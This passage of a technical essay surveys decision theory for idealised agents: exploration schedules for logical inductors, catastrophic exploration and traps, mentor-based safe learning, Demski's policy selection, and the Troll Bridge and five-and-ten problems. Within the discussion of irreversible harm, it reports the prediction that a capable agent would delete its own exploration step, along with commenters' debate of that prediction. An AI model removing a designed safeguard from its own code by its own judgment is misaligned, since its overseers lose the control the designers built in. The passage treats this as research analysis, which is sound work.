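A cleverer trader could bet only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Suppose these are the days when the choice matters most. On the kth of them, the agent explores with probability 1/2ᵏ, and these probabilities again add up to 1. The trader may therefore keep the agent away from the good action on all the important days while losing only a limited amount. The same strategy works against any shrinking exploration rate that traders can calculate quickly, because they can always choose days that are far enough apart.

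Garrabrant's solution is to guarantee enough exploration on every set of days that an efficient trader could pick out. Each such set X gets a positive weight p(X), and the weights add up to 1. On day n, the agent explores with probability

Σ p(X) × Xₙ

The sum runs over all the sets. Xₙ is 1/k if day n is the kth day in X, and zero if day n is not in X. On the kth day of any set X, the agent therefore explores with a probability of at least p(X)/k. For example, if the powers of 2 have a weight of 0.1, the probability on day 1,024, the tenth of them, is at least 1%, compared with about 0.1% under the simple 1/n rule. The lower bounds p(X)/k add up to infinity over the days in X, so no set of days is safe for the trader. The overall rate still tends to zero, because every Xₙ does and the weights add up to only 1.

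The guarantee is about the very long run. If we count only the exploration that comes from the powers of 2's own weight of 0.1, the expected number of explorations on those days doesn't reach one until the 12,367th power of 2, a day number with more than 3,700 digits.

Slow feedback creates a gap in the proof that the agent will explore infinitely often. The proof again relies on traders. If the market gave exploration a probability of 1/k on the kth day of some set and the agent never explored, a trader could sell shares in "the agent explores today" and make 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … dollars, an unlimited profit. But the trader may have to wait a long time to find out whether the agent explored. If it keeps selling before it finds out, its possible debts grow without limit, so it does not count as exploiting the market. If it waits for each result before selling again, it may be able to sell only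 on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which earns it at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 dollars.

Exploration may still continue, but the obvious argument no longer shows that it must. The argument works again if traders can pick out an infinite subset of days for which news of whether the agent explored arrives within an easily computable delay. The scheme gives that subset its own weight, so the agent explores on infinitely many of those days.

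A shrinking exploration rate can also bring back the cosmic-ray problem. If the chance of damage stays the same while exploration becomes rarer, e eventually falls below 21d. An agent that has already learned to go right is safe, because it goes right on purpose nearly every time. But an agent that is still going left at that point will explore too rarely to learn to go right.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) replaces random acts with tests of hypotheses. A hypothesis recommends an option in each round and promises a certain reward. The agent also estimates its reward, and these estimates must not be too high on average in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent estimates, the agent can keep rejecting it only if it has tried the recommendations and the rewards have fallen further and further short of the promises.

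In the five-and-ten problem, one hypothesis always recommends taking the $10 and promises $10. An agent that always took the $5 and expected $5 would be rejecting this hypothesis every day. To justify the rejections, it would have to test the hypothesis, but every test would pay the promised $10. The agent must therefore raise its estimate to $10 on all but finitely many days, and because it may not overestimate, it must take the $10 on nearly all of them. It never has to test a hypothesis that accurately promises less than the agent already expects. But for every bad action, some hypothesis will promise a high reward, and the agent has to keep testing those hypotheses too.

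### Harm that cannot be undone

All these schemes assume that an agent can recover from a bad experiment. Garrabrant notes that even a small probability of a bad action could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions. *Musings on Exploration* gives the examples of launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward when close to the ground, and overwriting one's own source code with random bits.

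A shrinking rate does not help. Suppose one action destroys everything of value, and the agent takes it only when it explores, with probability 1/n on day n. The probability that it has avoided the action from day 2 to day N is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × (N − 1)/N = 1/N

After 1,000 days, the chance that the agent has never taken the action is 0.1%, and it tends to zero. With a rate of 1/2ⁿ, the agent would have about a 58% chance of avoiding the action forever, but a rich trader can survive exploration at that rate. The account of density-zero exploration acknowledges the conflict: an agent should never take such an action, but the first condition requires it to take every action infinitely often.

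*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a related result for a very broad class of learners, those that are asymptotically optimal in the strong sense. In any computable environment, such a learner's performance eventually approaches the best possible from wherever it has ended up. It shows that for any event, including the agent's own destruction, either the event happens or the agent permanently loses the ability to bring it about. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer bring about its own destruction incapacitated, since this would be a great loss of ability for an advanced agent in the real world.

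The proof assumes that the agent can't secure nearly perfect rewards forever. The agent can then never rule out that some plan would lead to something better, so it has to try every plan infinitely often. If each attempt at a certain plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving m attempts is at most 0.99ᵐ, which falls below 1% after 459 attempts. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the same point about traps, which such an agent has to explore "because they might contain hidden treasure". An agent that falls into a trap can still meet the standard of optimality, because all its actions there are equally bad and therefore equally optimal.

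*Musings on Exploration* predicts that a capable agent would delete its exploration step, because the agent believes the policy with the highest expected utility is better than the same policy with random departures. It argues that an agent should explore only when it expects the information to be worth more than the utility it loses by exploring, and believes the action is not a trap. AIXI, which maximises expected reward over its whole future, already explores for this reason. Garrabrant's agent can't make this calculation, because each day has a separate utility and nothing it does today can make later days worse.

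The drawback is that the agent has to judge the value of information using the same beliefs that may be wrong. With Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, for example, AIXI never tries a different policy. The essay acknowledges that exploration steps would solve this problem, but expresses the hope that an agent can usually find evidence about a trap without entering it, just as people can learn from small nuclear tests what a full arsenal would do. A commenter objects that some hypotheses predict well until a critical moment, so no earlier evidence would show that they are wrong.

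Another commenter replies that similar but simpler agents do most of the exploration an agent learns from. An agent with an enormous brain could simulate one with a slightly smaller brain facing the five-and-ten problem, and see how much money it gets from taking each bill. Each agent would still have some chance of exploring disastrously, but few would do so. The essay's writer answers that the standard agent still explores infinitely often, however much it learns from others.

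Both are right about different cases. An agent that makes one decision and explores with probability 0.001 has only a 0.1% chance of disaster, and it can learn from what simpler agents found. If it makes 1,000 such decisions, and exploring is fatal in each, that chance rises to about 63%.

A third commenter doubts that an agent would delete its exploration step. If the step is useful and the agent can recognise this, it has a reason to keep it. Similarly, the commenter argues, an agent could see that without the chicken rule it could no longer reason about the actions it does not take. But a sound agent never triggers the chicken rule, whereas exploration requires taking bad actions. If one of those actions is fatal, keeping the step is much harder to justify. The commenter also warns that the comparison may not hold, because Löb's theorem, which shapes what is known about agents that keep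 or change their own code, does not carry over when "provable" becomes "at least 95% probable".

Some recent work looks for other ways to learn about dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that hands control to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot from what happens next. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) let an agent ask a mentor for help and apply the answers to similar situations. They prove that the agent's total requests for help and its total loss relative to the best policy both grow more slowly than its running time, even when some mistakes are permanent.

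*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) gives the agent no mentor but lets it decline to act. The agent experiments only when its situation is similar enough to familiar ones that a mistake could not be catastrophic. If every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent cannot explore safely, and no method can keep its total losses growing more slowly than time.

An agent can learn from a mentor that flying into the ground is fatal, without trying it. A mentor is less useful when the outcome depends on what other people expect of the agent itself, as in the security guard's case. An interviewer may trust a human guard who has never stolen anything, but the agent can't learn from this how the interviewer would treat an applicant with the agent's own source code.

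## Exploring among whole policies when there are very many

A random theft shows an agent what happens when it steals unexpectedly. To learn how interviewers treat a guard who reliably steals, or one who reliably doesn't, the agent would have to follow that policy long enough for the interviewers to find out. It would then be exploring among policies instead of actions, in a way other people can foresee.

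In a Prisoner's Dilemma, though, an opponent can exploit an agent whose cooperation it foresees. A policy can avoid this by making the agent's cooperation depend on the opponent's.

### A policy that makes cooperation pay

*Predictable Exploration* calls one such policy NicerBot. An agent that follows it estimates the probability that the other player will cooperate, then cooperates with a slightly higher probability. Take the payoffs from the earlier game against a copy: 2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 to 0 in favour of a lone defector. If the opponent cooperates with probability q and the agent with probability r, the opponent's expected payoff is

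1 + 2r − q

If the agent always adds 0.01 to its estimate, r is q + 0.01, up to a maximum of 1. An opponent that always defects then gets 1.02. The opponent does best by cooperating 99% of the time, which earns it 2.01 and the agent 1.98. An agent that sometimes follows NicerBot, against an opponent who can tell when it does, therefore finds that it earns almost twice as much as it would from mutual defection. It can then adopt NicerBot on other days too.

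According to the essay, however, many opponents would not respond like this. Agents that learn from random actions, like Garrabrant's, treat the other player's estimate as fixed and defect. A shrewder opponent may also defect, waiting for the agent to explore an even more generous policy. What the agent learns about a policy therefore depends on how its opponents choose to react to its experiments.

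The opponent also has to foresee which policy the agent will explore, while the agent must not. The essay solves this by letting the agent choose its policy after thinking for less time than the opponent has.

### Choosing early and acting late

Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski 2017) turns this idea into a precisely defined agent that consults the same logical inductor at two stages. The agent picks a policy using an early state of the market, which reflects little computation. That policy then acts on prices from a later state, after the market has run for longer. On day n, the agent works as follows.

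```
m         = f(n), where f(n) is much smaller than n
best(n)   = the policy p in Π(n) with the highest
            E_m[ U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p ]
policy(n) = on exploration days: a random member of Π(n)
            on other days:       best(n)
A(n)      = the action that policy(n) assigns to the prices of day n
```

Π(n) is the list of policies under consideration, and each is a program that takes in market prices and returns an action. E_m is an expectation based on the prices of day m. Demski suggests f(n) = log(n) as one possibility. With logarithms to base 2, the agent would choose its policy for day 1,000,000 using the market prices from about day 20.

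The second line refers to an unspecified day x because n may be so large that sentences mentioning it can be too long for anyone in the early market to be trading yet. The early market therefore evaluates each policy for a typical day whose early stage is m, and the policy can take the actual day into account later.

The exploration days, and the policies the agent tries on them, look random to the market of day m, so every policy on the list has a positive probability when the agent compares them. Another player who can compute as much as the market of day n can work out which policy the agent picked and respond to it. Demski thinks an agent has only ordinary evidential conditioning, but that it works much better from an early state in which the agent doesn't yet know what it will do.

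The agent solves the five-and-ten problem for the same reason Garrabrant's exploring agent does. It sometimes adopts a policy of taking the $10, so the early prices come to reflect what that policy earns.

Exploring whole policies can also do well in Garrabrant's version of Newcomb's problem, where an agent that explored single actions got about $11 a day. If the market of day n has had time to work out the policy that the market of day m chose, it acts like the much stronger predictor, which rewards the agent for exploring the policy of taking the $5. The agent then learns to take the $5 and gets about $105 a day.

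In the scandal example, the agent learns to keep its money, because the early market compares the policies before any message arrives.

An agent that searches for proofs has no obvious equivalent of the early market. A comment on *Predictable Exploration* considers a predictor that reasons in a stronger theory than PA. The agent would have to stop early enough for the predictor to prove what it will do, but late enough to check that the predictor makes no mistakes in the time it has. There is probably no such moment, because of the version of Löb's theorem for limited reasoners. There probably is one for a logical inductor, because it can learn from experience to trust a stronger theory.

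### Why the list of policies must grow slowly

The list Π(n) has to grow to include the best policy eventually. But if it grows too fast, most of the policies on it are always new, and the early market's estimates of their value are poor. Picking the highest of many poor estimates favours the policies that are most overestimated. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 policies are all worth 5 and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate will then be about 8.2 on average.

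A logical inductor has to learn any pattern that an efficient trader could exploit, as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains. Demski's remedy relies on the inductor learning one such pattern, which is that the chosen policy keeps earning some amount δ less than its price implied.

A trader may be unable to tell which policy will have the highest estimate, because trading strategies must respond smoothly to prices and a tiny change in prices can alter which policy ranks first. But the trader can bet that every policy with an estimate within ε of the highest is overvalued. If ε is smaller than δ, the trader profits whichever of these policies the agent adopts, and its bets lower the estimates.

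This works only if the list is short enough for a trader to go through in the time available at the early stage. Demski did not calculate how fast the list could grow, but thought it quite likely that some rate would work.

This argument protects the agent only from overvalued policies. It still needs enough exploration to correct the price of an undervalued one.

### How early to decide

Demski calls the method "a dirty trick", mainly because nothing in it determines f. Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging problem shows why the choice of f matters. In the version described in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. After heads, it asks the agent for $10. After tails, it gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45, but an agent that has already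 seen heads only loses by paying.

The same problem can use a mathematical fact instead of a coin, such as whether a distant digit of π is even. If the market of day m can't yet calculate the digit, its parity is as uncertain as a coin flip, and the agent adopts the policy of paying. If that market can already calculate the digit, the agent refuses. A more slowly growing f makes the agent pay even when the digit is fairly easy to calculate, but it also makes the agent choose its policy using an earlier, less informed market. With f(n) = log₂(n), the agent can't use the market of day 100 to choose its policies until day 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

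Some information may arrive too early for any choice of f to help. Demski imagines a creator who runs an agent only if its code shows that it will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. If the early market has no information about whether the agent exists, it can rate planting flowers as a good policy. But a designer might reasonably give the market basic facts about the agent from the start. Those facts could imply that the agent exists, and the market would then rate planting flowers as purely a loss.

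In the comments, Stuart Armstrong asks whether the agent could look for such problems at the beginning and decide as soon as it finds one. Demski answers that the market's initial beliefs are too poor to recognise them. Richard Ngo suggests another layer, in which the market of day f(f(n)) decides how the market of day f(n) should choose. On day 1,000,000, the market of about day 4 would then make the first decision.

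Martín Soto replies that extra layers protect the agent from learning too much but leave more to a first stage that has very little information. He thinks the problem has no general solution, because a designer would need to know in advance which information the agent should use. Demski would look to human intuitions about what an agent should ignore. The agent may give influence to beings we don't think exist if it ignores too much, and may miss chances to cooperate if it ignores too little.

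*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* argues that agents which decide before they learn will probably do worse on average in complex environments. They may be stuck with poor initial beliefs and may coordinate less well with each other. A logical inductor's early beliefs are a particularly weak basis for permanent decisions because, as Demski and colleagues point out, they can be almost anything.

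Demski and colleagues suggest that how much information the agent should ignore depends on what the predictor takes into account. In their variant of counterfactual mugging, the coin's bias is unknown and the agent first watches some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after the tosses it actually saw, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay unless the probability of heads is above 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. An agent with one fixed early stage can't make this distinction just by choosing f well. Its chosen policy would have to do so, and the early market would have to be good enough to pick such a policy.

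### More policies than an agent could ever try

The list must also stay short because the number of possible policies is enormous. If an agent has two possible actions and its observations are 10 bits long, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible observations. A policy assigns one of the two actions to each of them, so the number of policies is

2¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸

If the agent explores with total probability 0.01, spread evenly over all the policies, each has a probability of about 5.6 × 10⁻³¹¹. If the agent chooses a policy once a day, it will take about 10³¹⁰ days on average to try any particular one, while the universe is about 5 × 10¹² days old.

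These probabilities are positive, so every policy has a defined conditional expected utility. But an ordinary computer may round them to zero, which would make the conditional expected utility 0/0 again. With 11-bit observations, for example, each policy's share would be about 3 × 10⁻⁶¹⁹, which is too small for the standard 64-bit number format.

Growing the list gradually doesn't avoid the wait. Even if the list doubled in length each time the early market advanced a day, it would not include all 2¹⁰²⁴ policies until m reached 1,024. With f(n) = log₂(n), that happens on day 2¹⁰²⁴.

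### A threshold that some policy always fails to reach

Garrabrant's agent explored by taking any action whose probability fell below a threshold. The following analysis of an agent that applies this rule to policies is the author's own.

Suppose there are N policies, and the agent must adopt any policy whose probability is below t. It will adopt exactly one policy, so the probabilities add up to 1. If none were below t, they would add up to at least N × t, which is more than 1 when N is greater than 1/t. So with that many policies, at least one always has a probability below t, and the agent always follows this rule instead of comparing expected utilities.

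With a threshold of 1%, this happens whenever there are more than 100 policies. An agent with two actions and 3-bit observations has 2⁸ = 256. If it goes through its policies in a fixed order and adopts the first one below the threshold, the market's prices will come to reflect this. The price of each policy near the top of the list should settle at about 1%, by the same reasoning as for Garrabrant's two bills. The agent then nearly always adopts one of roughly the first 100 policies, regardless of how good they are.

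A designer can avoid this by lowering the threshold. If the best policy is to keep a probability of 99%, the other N − 1 policies can share at most 1%, so t can be at most 0.01/(N − 1). For 10-bit observations, this limit is again about 5.6 × 10⁻³¹¹. The threshold rule then gives each policy no more exploration than spreading 1% evenly would.

The original chicken rule, which responds to proofs, has no such limit, because however many policies there are, PA may fail to prove anything about which one the agent chooses. The rule has a different problem, which is that it assumes the agent can take every option. This analysis is also the author's own.

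That assumption can fail with whole policies. A machine with 10¹² bits of memory has at most 2 to the power of 10¹² states, so it can carry out at most that many policies. If its observations are 40 bits long, about five characters of text, there are 2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹² possible observations. With two actions, there are 2 to the power of 1.1 × 10¹² policies, and nearly all of them are too complicated for the machine to carry out.

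A finite but enormous check of the machine's possible states would prove that it never adopts such a policy. An agent with a proof oracle would learn that this is provable, and the rule would require it to adopt the policy immediately. It can't do so, and because the rule comes first in its program, it never reaches the step where it compares its options.

This second difficulty is fairly simple to fix. The designer can exclude, from both the rule and the comparison, any policy that the machine can't run. The agent doesn't need to know what these policies are worth, and leaving them in the comparison would be dangerous because an impossible policy may have any spurious value, including the highest. The designer must therefore specify in advance which programs the agent can run, as Demski's list does.

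### What a small probability does to an estimate

As with rare actions, the estimated value of a policy can be unreliable when the agent is unlikely to adopt it. Kosoy and Appel (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, study reasoners that don't have time to calculate an exact answer. In their opening example, a friend offers a bet on whether the number on a passing car's licence plate, 7614829, is prime. Someone who can't factorise the number can still check a few small divisors and use the known frequency of primes to estimate the probability at about 22%.

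An estimator is optimal in their sense if no other efficient program has a noticeably smaller average squared error. A slightly stronger version requires that no efficient program can predict the direction of the estimator's errors. Both versions allow a small error δ, which typically shrinks as the reasoner gets more computing power.

To estimate the value of a policy, the agent can divide its estimate of "utility, counted only if I adopt the policy" by its estimate of the probability that it adopts the policy. Kosoy and Appel prove that the result is an optimal estimate for the cases where the condition holds, but with a larger permitted error:

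permitted error given the condition = δ / Pr(condition)

If the condition has a probability of 0.01, the permitted error is 100 times as large as without the condition. A related result concerns calibration, which requires that when an estimator gives values between, say, 30 and 40, the true average also lies in that range. The permitted deviation grows with the square root of 1/Pr, where Pr is the probability that the estimator gives a value in the range.

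For any one of 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, the guarantee is practically useless. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1 and the agent needs to know the value of a policy with probability 5.6 × 10⁻³¹¹ to within 0.01. Then δ must be about 5.6 × 10⁻³¹³. In one case Kosoy and Appel consider, δ is proportional to 1/(K + 1), where K measures computing resources, so K would have to be around 10³¹², ignoring constant factors.

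The theorem gives only an upper bound on the error, so the actual error may be smaller. An agent that understands its environment may know exactly what a rare policy would earn, just as the trading agent's calculation was correct however small the probability of paying. But an agent that relies only on this bound has no reason to trust its estimates of rare policies.

Kosoy and Appel also have a more encouraging result. Normally, two optimal estimators of a conditional value need to agree only where the condition holds. But if it is hard enough to tell that the condition is false, they must give nearly the same answers on average over all cases, including those where it is false. "What if?" questions then have well-defined answers even for things that don't happen. This supports Demski's idea of choosing a policy before the agent can tell which ones it will reject. But the result requires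 the condition's estimated probability to stay above a sufficiently high minimum, and 2¹⁰²⁴ policies can't all have a probability above 2⁻¹⁰²⁴.

### Trying fewer policies

The simplest way to reduce the number of policies to explore is to consider only a small class of them. *Predictable Exploration* suggests policies that depend on a few key beliefs, as NicerBot depends only on the other player's probability of cooperating. If an agent with 10-bit observations uses only two of the bits, it distinguishes four situations and has 2⁴ = 16 policies. If it explores with a total probability of 0.01, each policy has a probability of 0.000625, so the agent tries each about once every 1,600 days.

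A small class of policies can be more useful than its size suggests because, as Demski notes, most of the interesting policies are fairly simple programs that leave the difficult computation to the later market. For example, "Take the action with the highest expected utility at today's prices" is a very short program that can respond sensibly to many different situations.

An agent restricted this way can't discover a good policy outside the class. For example, if the two bits it uses don't reveal whether the researcher's message has arrived, it can't learn to act differently when it has. Exploring shorter programs more often is a less drastic restriction. If a 20-bit program gets a 2⁻²⁰ share of the exploration, the agent tries it about once in 100 million days. But most policies for 10-bit observations have no description much shorter than their full table of 1,024 entries, so the agent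 will practically never try them.

### Learning from similar policies

An agent can also use what it learns about one policy to evaluate others. If each entry in a policy contributes separately to utility, the agent needs to estimate only 1,024 × 2 = 2,048 numbers, and it can learn them by exploring single actions. But then it has little reason to explore whole policies, which matter when someone responds to what the agent would do in situations that may never arise.

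Even then, other people may care about only a few of a policy's entries. Suppose an interviewer wants to know only whether the applicant would steal when nobody is watching. Half of all policies contain the answer "no", so if the agent explores all policies evenly with a total probability of 0.01, it tries one of these with probability 0.005. It can learn how the interviewer treats honest applicants without trying any particular policy twice.

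This works only if the agent groups its policies by the right entry, and it also depends on what else the explored policies do. A policy drawn at random from all 2¹⁰²⁴ assigns each action to about half of the 1,024 observations (between 480 and 544 in about 95% of cases). An agent following such a policy behaves erratically in almost every situation, and an interviewer who notices may reject it whether or not it steals. The agent would then undervalue honesty for much the same reason that the agent in the cosmic-ray example undervalued the right-hand path.

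A logical inductor has to generalise. Demski and colleagues consider policies that respond to everything the agent believes, so an observation is a complete list of market prices. A sentence stating such a list is far longer than any sentence the market prices at that time. The market therefore has no prices for sentences about these observations or about what a policy would do after them.

They describe an unpublished construction by Sam Eisenstat that consistently extends a logical inductor's beliefs to such long sentences. Martín Soto has proposed the further requirement that an agent which believes a general claim should also believe each instance of it, however long. An agent that believes "every policy of refusing to pay loses $0.6 million on average" would then apply this to a policy too long to have a price of its own. Demski and colleagues conjecture that requirements of this kind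 would be enough, but have not proved it.

### Small slips from the intended policy

Instead of drawing a whole policy at random, an agent could start with its preferred policy and change each entry independently with a small probability. These changes are called trembles. Most of the policies it tries will then be close to a sensible one. The probabilities below assume ten possible observations, two actions and a 1% chance of a tremble at each observation.

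| Change to the preferred policy | Probability |
|---|---|
| no change | 0.904 |
| one particular entry | 0.0091 |
| two particular entries | 0.000092 |
| all ten entries | 10⁻²⁰ |

The agent therefore gets plenty of evidence about policies that differ from its own in one entry. The same holds for longer policies if the trembles are small enough. With 1,024 observations, a 1% chance of a tremble in each entry would leave the preferred policy intact only 0.003% of the time. A chance of about 0.001% leaves it intact 99% of the time, and the agent still tries each one-entry change about once in 100,000 days.

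Others can respond to a tremble only if it happens when the agent chooses its policy, early enough for them to foresee its effects. If the agent trembles only when it acts, it learns no more than the security guard did from random thefts.

Trembles help little when the agent must change many entries together. Demski and colleagues give an example in which an agent presses a red or green button, loses its memory, and then chooses again, knowing this is its second try. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. An agent that considers one entry at a time may press red both times, because on each try it expects to press red on the other.

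Adding a 1% tremble to this example doesn't change the agent's choice. If it presses green on one try, the other press is green only 1% of the time, so green is worth 0.01 × 10 = $0.10. Red is worth 0.99 × 5 = $4.95. Green would be worth more only if the probability of a tremble were more than a third. An agent that compares whole policies can do better, because it presses green twice by accident once in 10,000 attempts and gets $10 when it does.

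If the agent has to make ten presses instead, and gets $10 only if all ten are green and $5 only if all ten are red, a switch from all red to all green has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. At one attempt per second, the agent would wait about three trillion years. If it considers one entry at a time, the tremble probability would have to exceed 48% before green looked better, so the agent would be pressing buttons almost at random.

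A designer could add a joint tremble that turns all the entries green at once, but would first have to realise that this combination was worth trying. Demski and colleagues still prefer to have an agent choose one entry at a time, to avoid conditioning on infinitely large policies. They prove that such an agent has no reason to modify itself, but their first proof assumes that it never gets stuck in cases like the one with the buttons. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable". Their next proof relies on narrower assumptions, but one of these still rules out some failures of coordination.

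## Troll Bridge: when the safeguard itself is punished

The chicken rule and random exploration both let an agent suppose, without contradiction, that it takes an action it would normally avoid. But in the supposed case, it takes the action only because the rule was triggered or because it is exploring. This is harmless if the outcome depends only on the action. If the outcome also depends on why the agent takes the action, the agent learns what happens when its safeguard causes the action, which may differ from what would happen if the agent chose it deliberately.

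### Proofs that exist only in nonstandard models

Slepnev's agent in Newcomb's problem takes only the closed box, but PA can't prove that it won't take both. A model of PA is any collection of objects, with its own addition and multiplication, in which all of PA's axioms are true. The ordinary whole numbers are one model. Nonstandard models contain 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by extra "numbers" that are larger than all of these. By Gödel's completeness theorem, PA proves exactly the sentences that are true in every model of PA. Since PA can't prove that the agent won't take both boxes, the agent takes both in at least one model.

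Every proof has a code number, so "PA proves P" means that some number is the code of a proof of P. In a nonstandard model, one of the extra numbers may fit the arithmetical definition of such a code even though it corresponds to no real, finite proof. In the models where the Newcomb agent takes both boxes, there is a fake proof of this kind that the agent doesn't take both, and the chicken rule then makes the agent take both.

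For a proof-based agent, an action leads to an outcome if the outcome holds in every model in which the agent takes that action. The fake proofs do no harm in Newcomb's problem, because the copy that makes the prediction takes both boxes whenever the agent does.

### A bill that pays nothing if the agent provably refuses it

Benja Fallenstein found a problem in which the fake proofs do matter. Taking the $5 always pays 5. Taking the $10 pays 10, unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take it, in which case it pays 0. Because PA is sound, it never proves this about an agent that takes the $10. Any agent that takes the $10 therefore gets 10, even a program that takes it without any reasoning.

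The agent that searches for proofs from the best outcome down to the worst takes the $5. Let Z be the sentence "if the agent takes the $10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose that PA proves Z and that the agent takes the $10.
2. PA easily proves that the $5 pays 5, so the search stops at 5 at the latest. The agent must therefore have taken the $10 because it found a proof that this pays 10 or 5.
3. That proof and the proof of Z give two different payoffs for the $10. Together they prove that the agent doesn't take it.
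4. By the rules of the problem, taking the $10 then pays 0.
5. So if PA proves Z, then Z is true. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves Z.

Every model in which this agent takes the $10 contains a fake proof that it doesn't, and the payoff in all of them is 0. A person would consider the case where the agent takes the $10 and no such proof exists, but none of the agent's models includes that case.

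Fallenstein was troubled that a designer gets no warning of the mistake. Suppose one action has the higher payoff if PA is consistent and another has the higher payoff if it isn't. PA can't prove what either action leads to, and a designer can see from the missing proofs that the agent may choose badly. But in Fallenstein's problem, PA proves exactly one payoff for each bill, so the agent seems to have all the information it needs.

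An agent whose theory also contains the axiom "PA is consistent" takes the $10 and gets 10. But that agent would fail a similar problem about what its stronger theory proves.

### Choosing whether arithmetic is consistent

In Sam Eisenstat's variant, described in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, the universe checks only whether PA is consistent, which has nothing to do with the agent. The programs are below, with the actions renamed after the two bills.

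```
U():
    if A() = 10:
        if PA is consistent:  return 10
        otherwise:            return 0
    otherwise:                return 5

A():
    if PA proves "if A() = 10 then U() = 10":  return 10
    otherwise:                                 return 5
```

Nearly all mathematicians believe that PA is consistent, so the $10 is worth 10. Yet PA proves that it is worth 0. The proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Let T be PA with the extra axiom "the agent takes the $10 and doesn't get 0".

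1. In T, the agent takes the $10 and gets something other than 0, so PA must be consistent.
2. The agent takes the $10 only if its search succeeds, so PA proves "if A() = 10 then U() = 10".
3. PA can verify that the search succeeds, so it also proves that the agent takes the $10, and hence that it gets 10.
4. T's extra axiom is thus something PA already proves. Since PA is consistent, T is consistent too.
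5. T has now proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent.

Adding the axiom to PA leads to a contradiction, so PA proves that the axiom is false. This means that if the agent takes the $10, it gets 0, so the agent takes the $5.

The spurious conditionals in the original five-and-ten problem followed from a proof that the agent wouldn't take the $10. PA has no such proof here, because in some nonstandard models PA is "inconsistent", so every search succeeds, and the agent takes the $10 and gets 0. The agent can therefore suppose without contradiction that it takes the $10, as the chicken rule was meant to ensure, but it still assigns that action the wrong value.

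Garrabrant conjectured, roughly, that if "A implies B" has a much shorter proof than "A implies not B", then B would really happen if A were true. Eisenstat built the example to refute this. In the example, PA proves that taking the $10 leads to 0 and has no proof of the opposite, so the conjecture gives the wrong answer. The conjecture also implies that PA would be inconsistent if the agent took the $10.

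Limiting the agent's search to proofs of at most n steps doesn't help. PA can then prove the opposite by running the agent until it fails to find a proof, but this takes more than n steps, while the length of Eisenstat's proof that the $10 leads to 0 grows only with the logarithm of n. According to *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, Fallenstein's problem is another counterexample to the conjecture, and Eisenstat later refuted a revised version.

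Eisenstat locates the mistake in line 2, where the argument goes from the agent's action back to its cause. If the agent takes the $10, its search must have succeeded. The inference is valid, but it is a bad way to imagine a different choice. In causal reasoning, one changes the action, holds its causes fixed, and asks only what follows. Eisenstat notes that no good way yet exists to do this for logical facts, such as whether a search succeeds.

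### The troll under the bridge

The same problem is better known as the story in Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits the results to Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the proof-based form, the troll blows it up if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, which would make the agent's reasons for crossing worthless. Crossing safely is worth 10, staying is worth 0, and being on the bridge when it explodes is worth −10. As in Eisenstat's variant, PA proves that crossing would lead to the explosion, so the agent stays.

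Demski objects to the agent's reason for not crossing, rather than to the decision itself. The bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, which an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove, so the agent could reasonably be unsure what would happen if it crossed. Instead, it is certain that the bridge would explode, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

One commenter finds the agent's reasoning quite sane. If the agent crossed, it would have proved that crossing was safe and hence that its own logic was consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge would explode. Another commenter replies that an observer who sees the agent step onto the bridge would be right to infer this, but the agent would not be right to infer it while deciding.

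Demski compares the agent to a chess player who sees that moving the queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so it is better not to make the move. Demski concedes that a move which looks bad for independent reasons may be a sign of more bad moves to come. The mistake is to think a move is bad solely because only a bad player would make it. Demski also concedes that the proof-based agent may not be making this mistake, since its inability to prove that the bridge is safe gives it an independent reason to distrust any crossing.

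An agent that weighs probabilities can also refuse to cross. Suppose it gives probability zero to everything its logic refutes, and follows a chicken rule that makes it cross if its probability of crossing is zero. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of this rule. If the agent thought there was a 99% chance of crossing for a good reason, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, far more than staying. But the agent proves that crossing leads to the explosion, so it gives the explosion probability 1 if it crosses, and stays. Because it treats the explosion as certain rather than as a risk, it would stay even if the explosion were worth −0.000001 instead of −10.

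### An agent that explores

In the exploration version of the problem, the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses because it is exploring. Demski sets the payoffs at 5 for staying, 10 for a safe crossing and 0 for an explosion.

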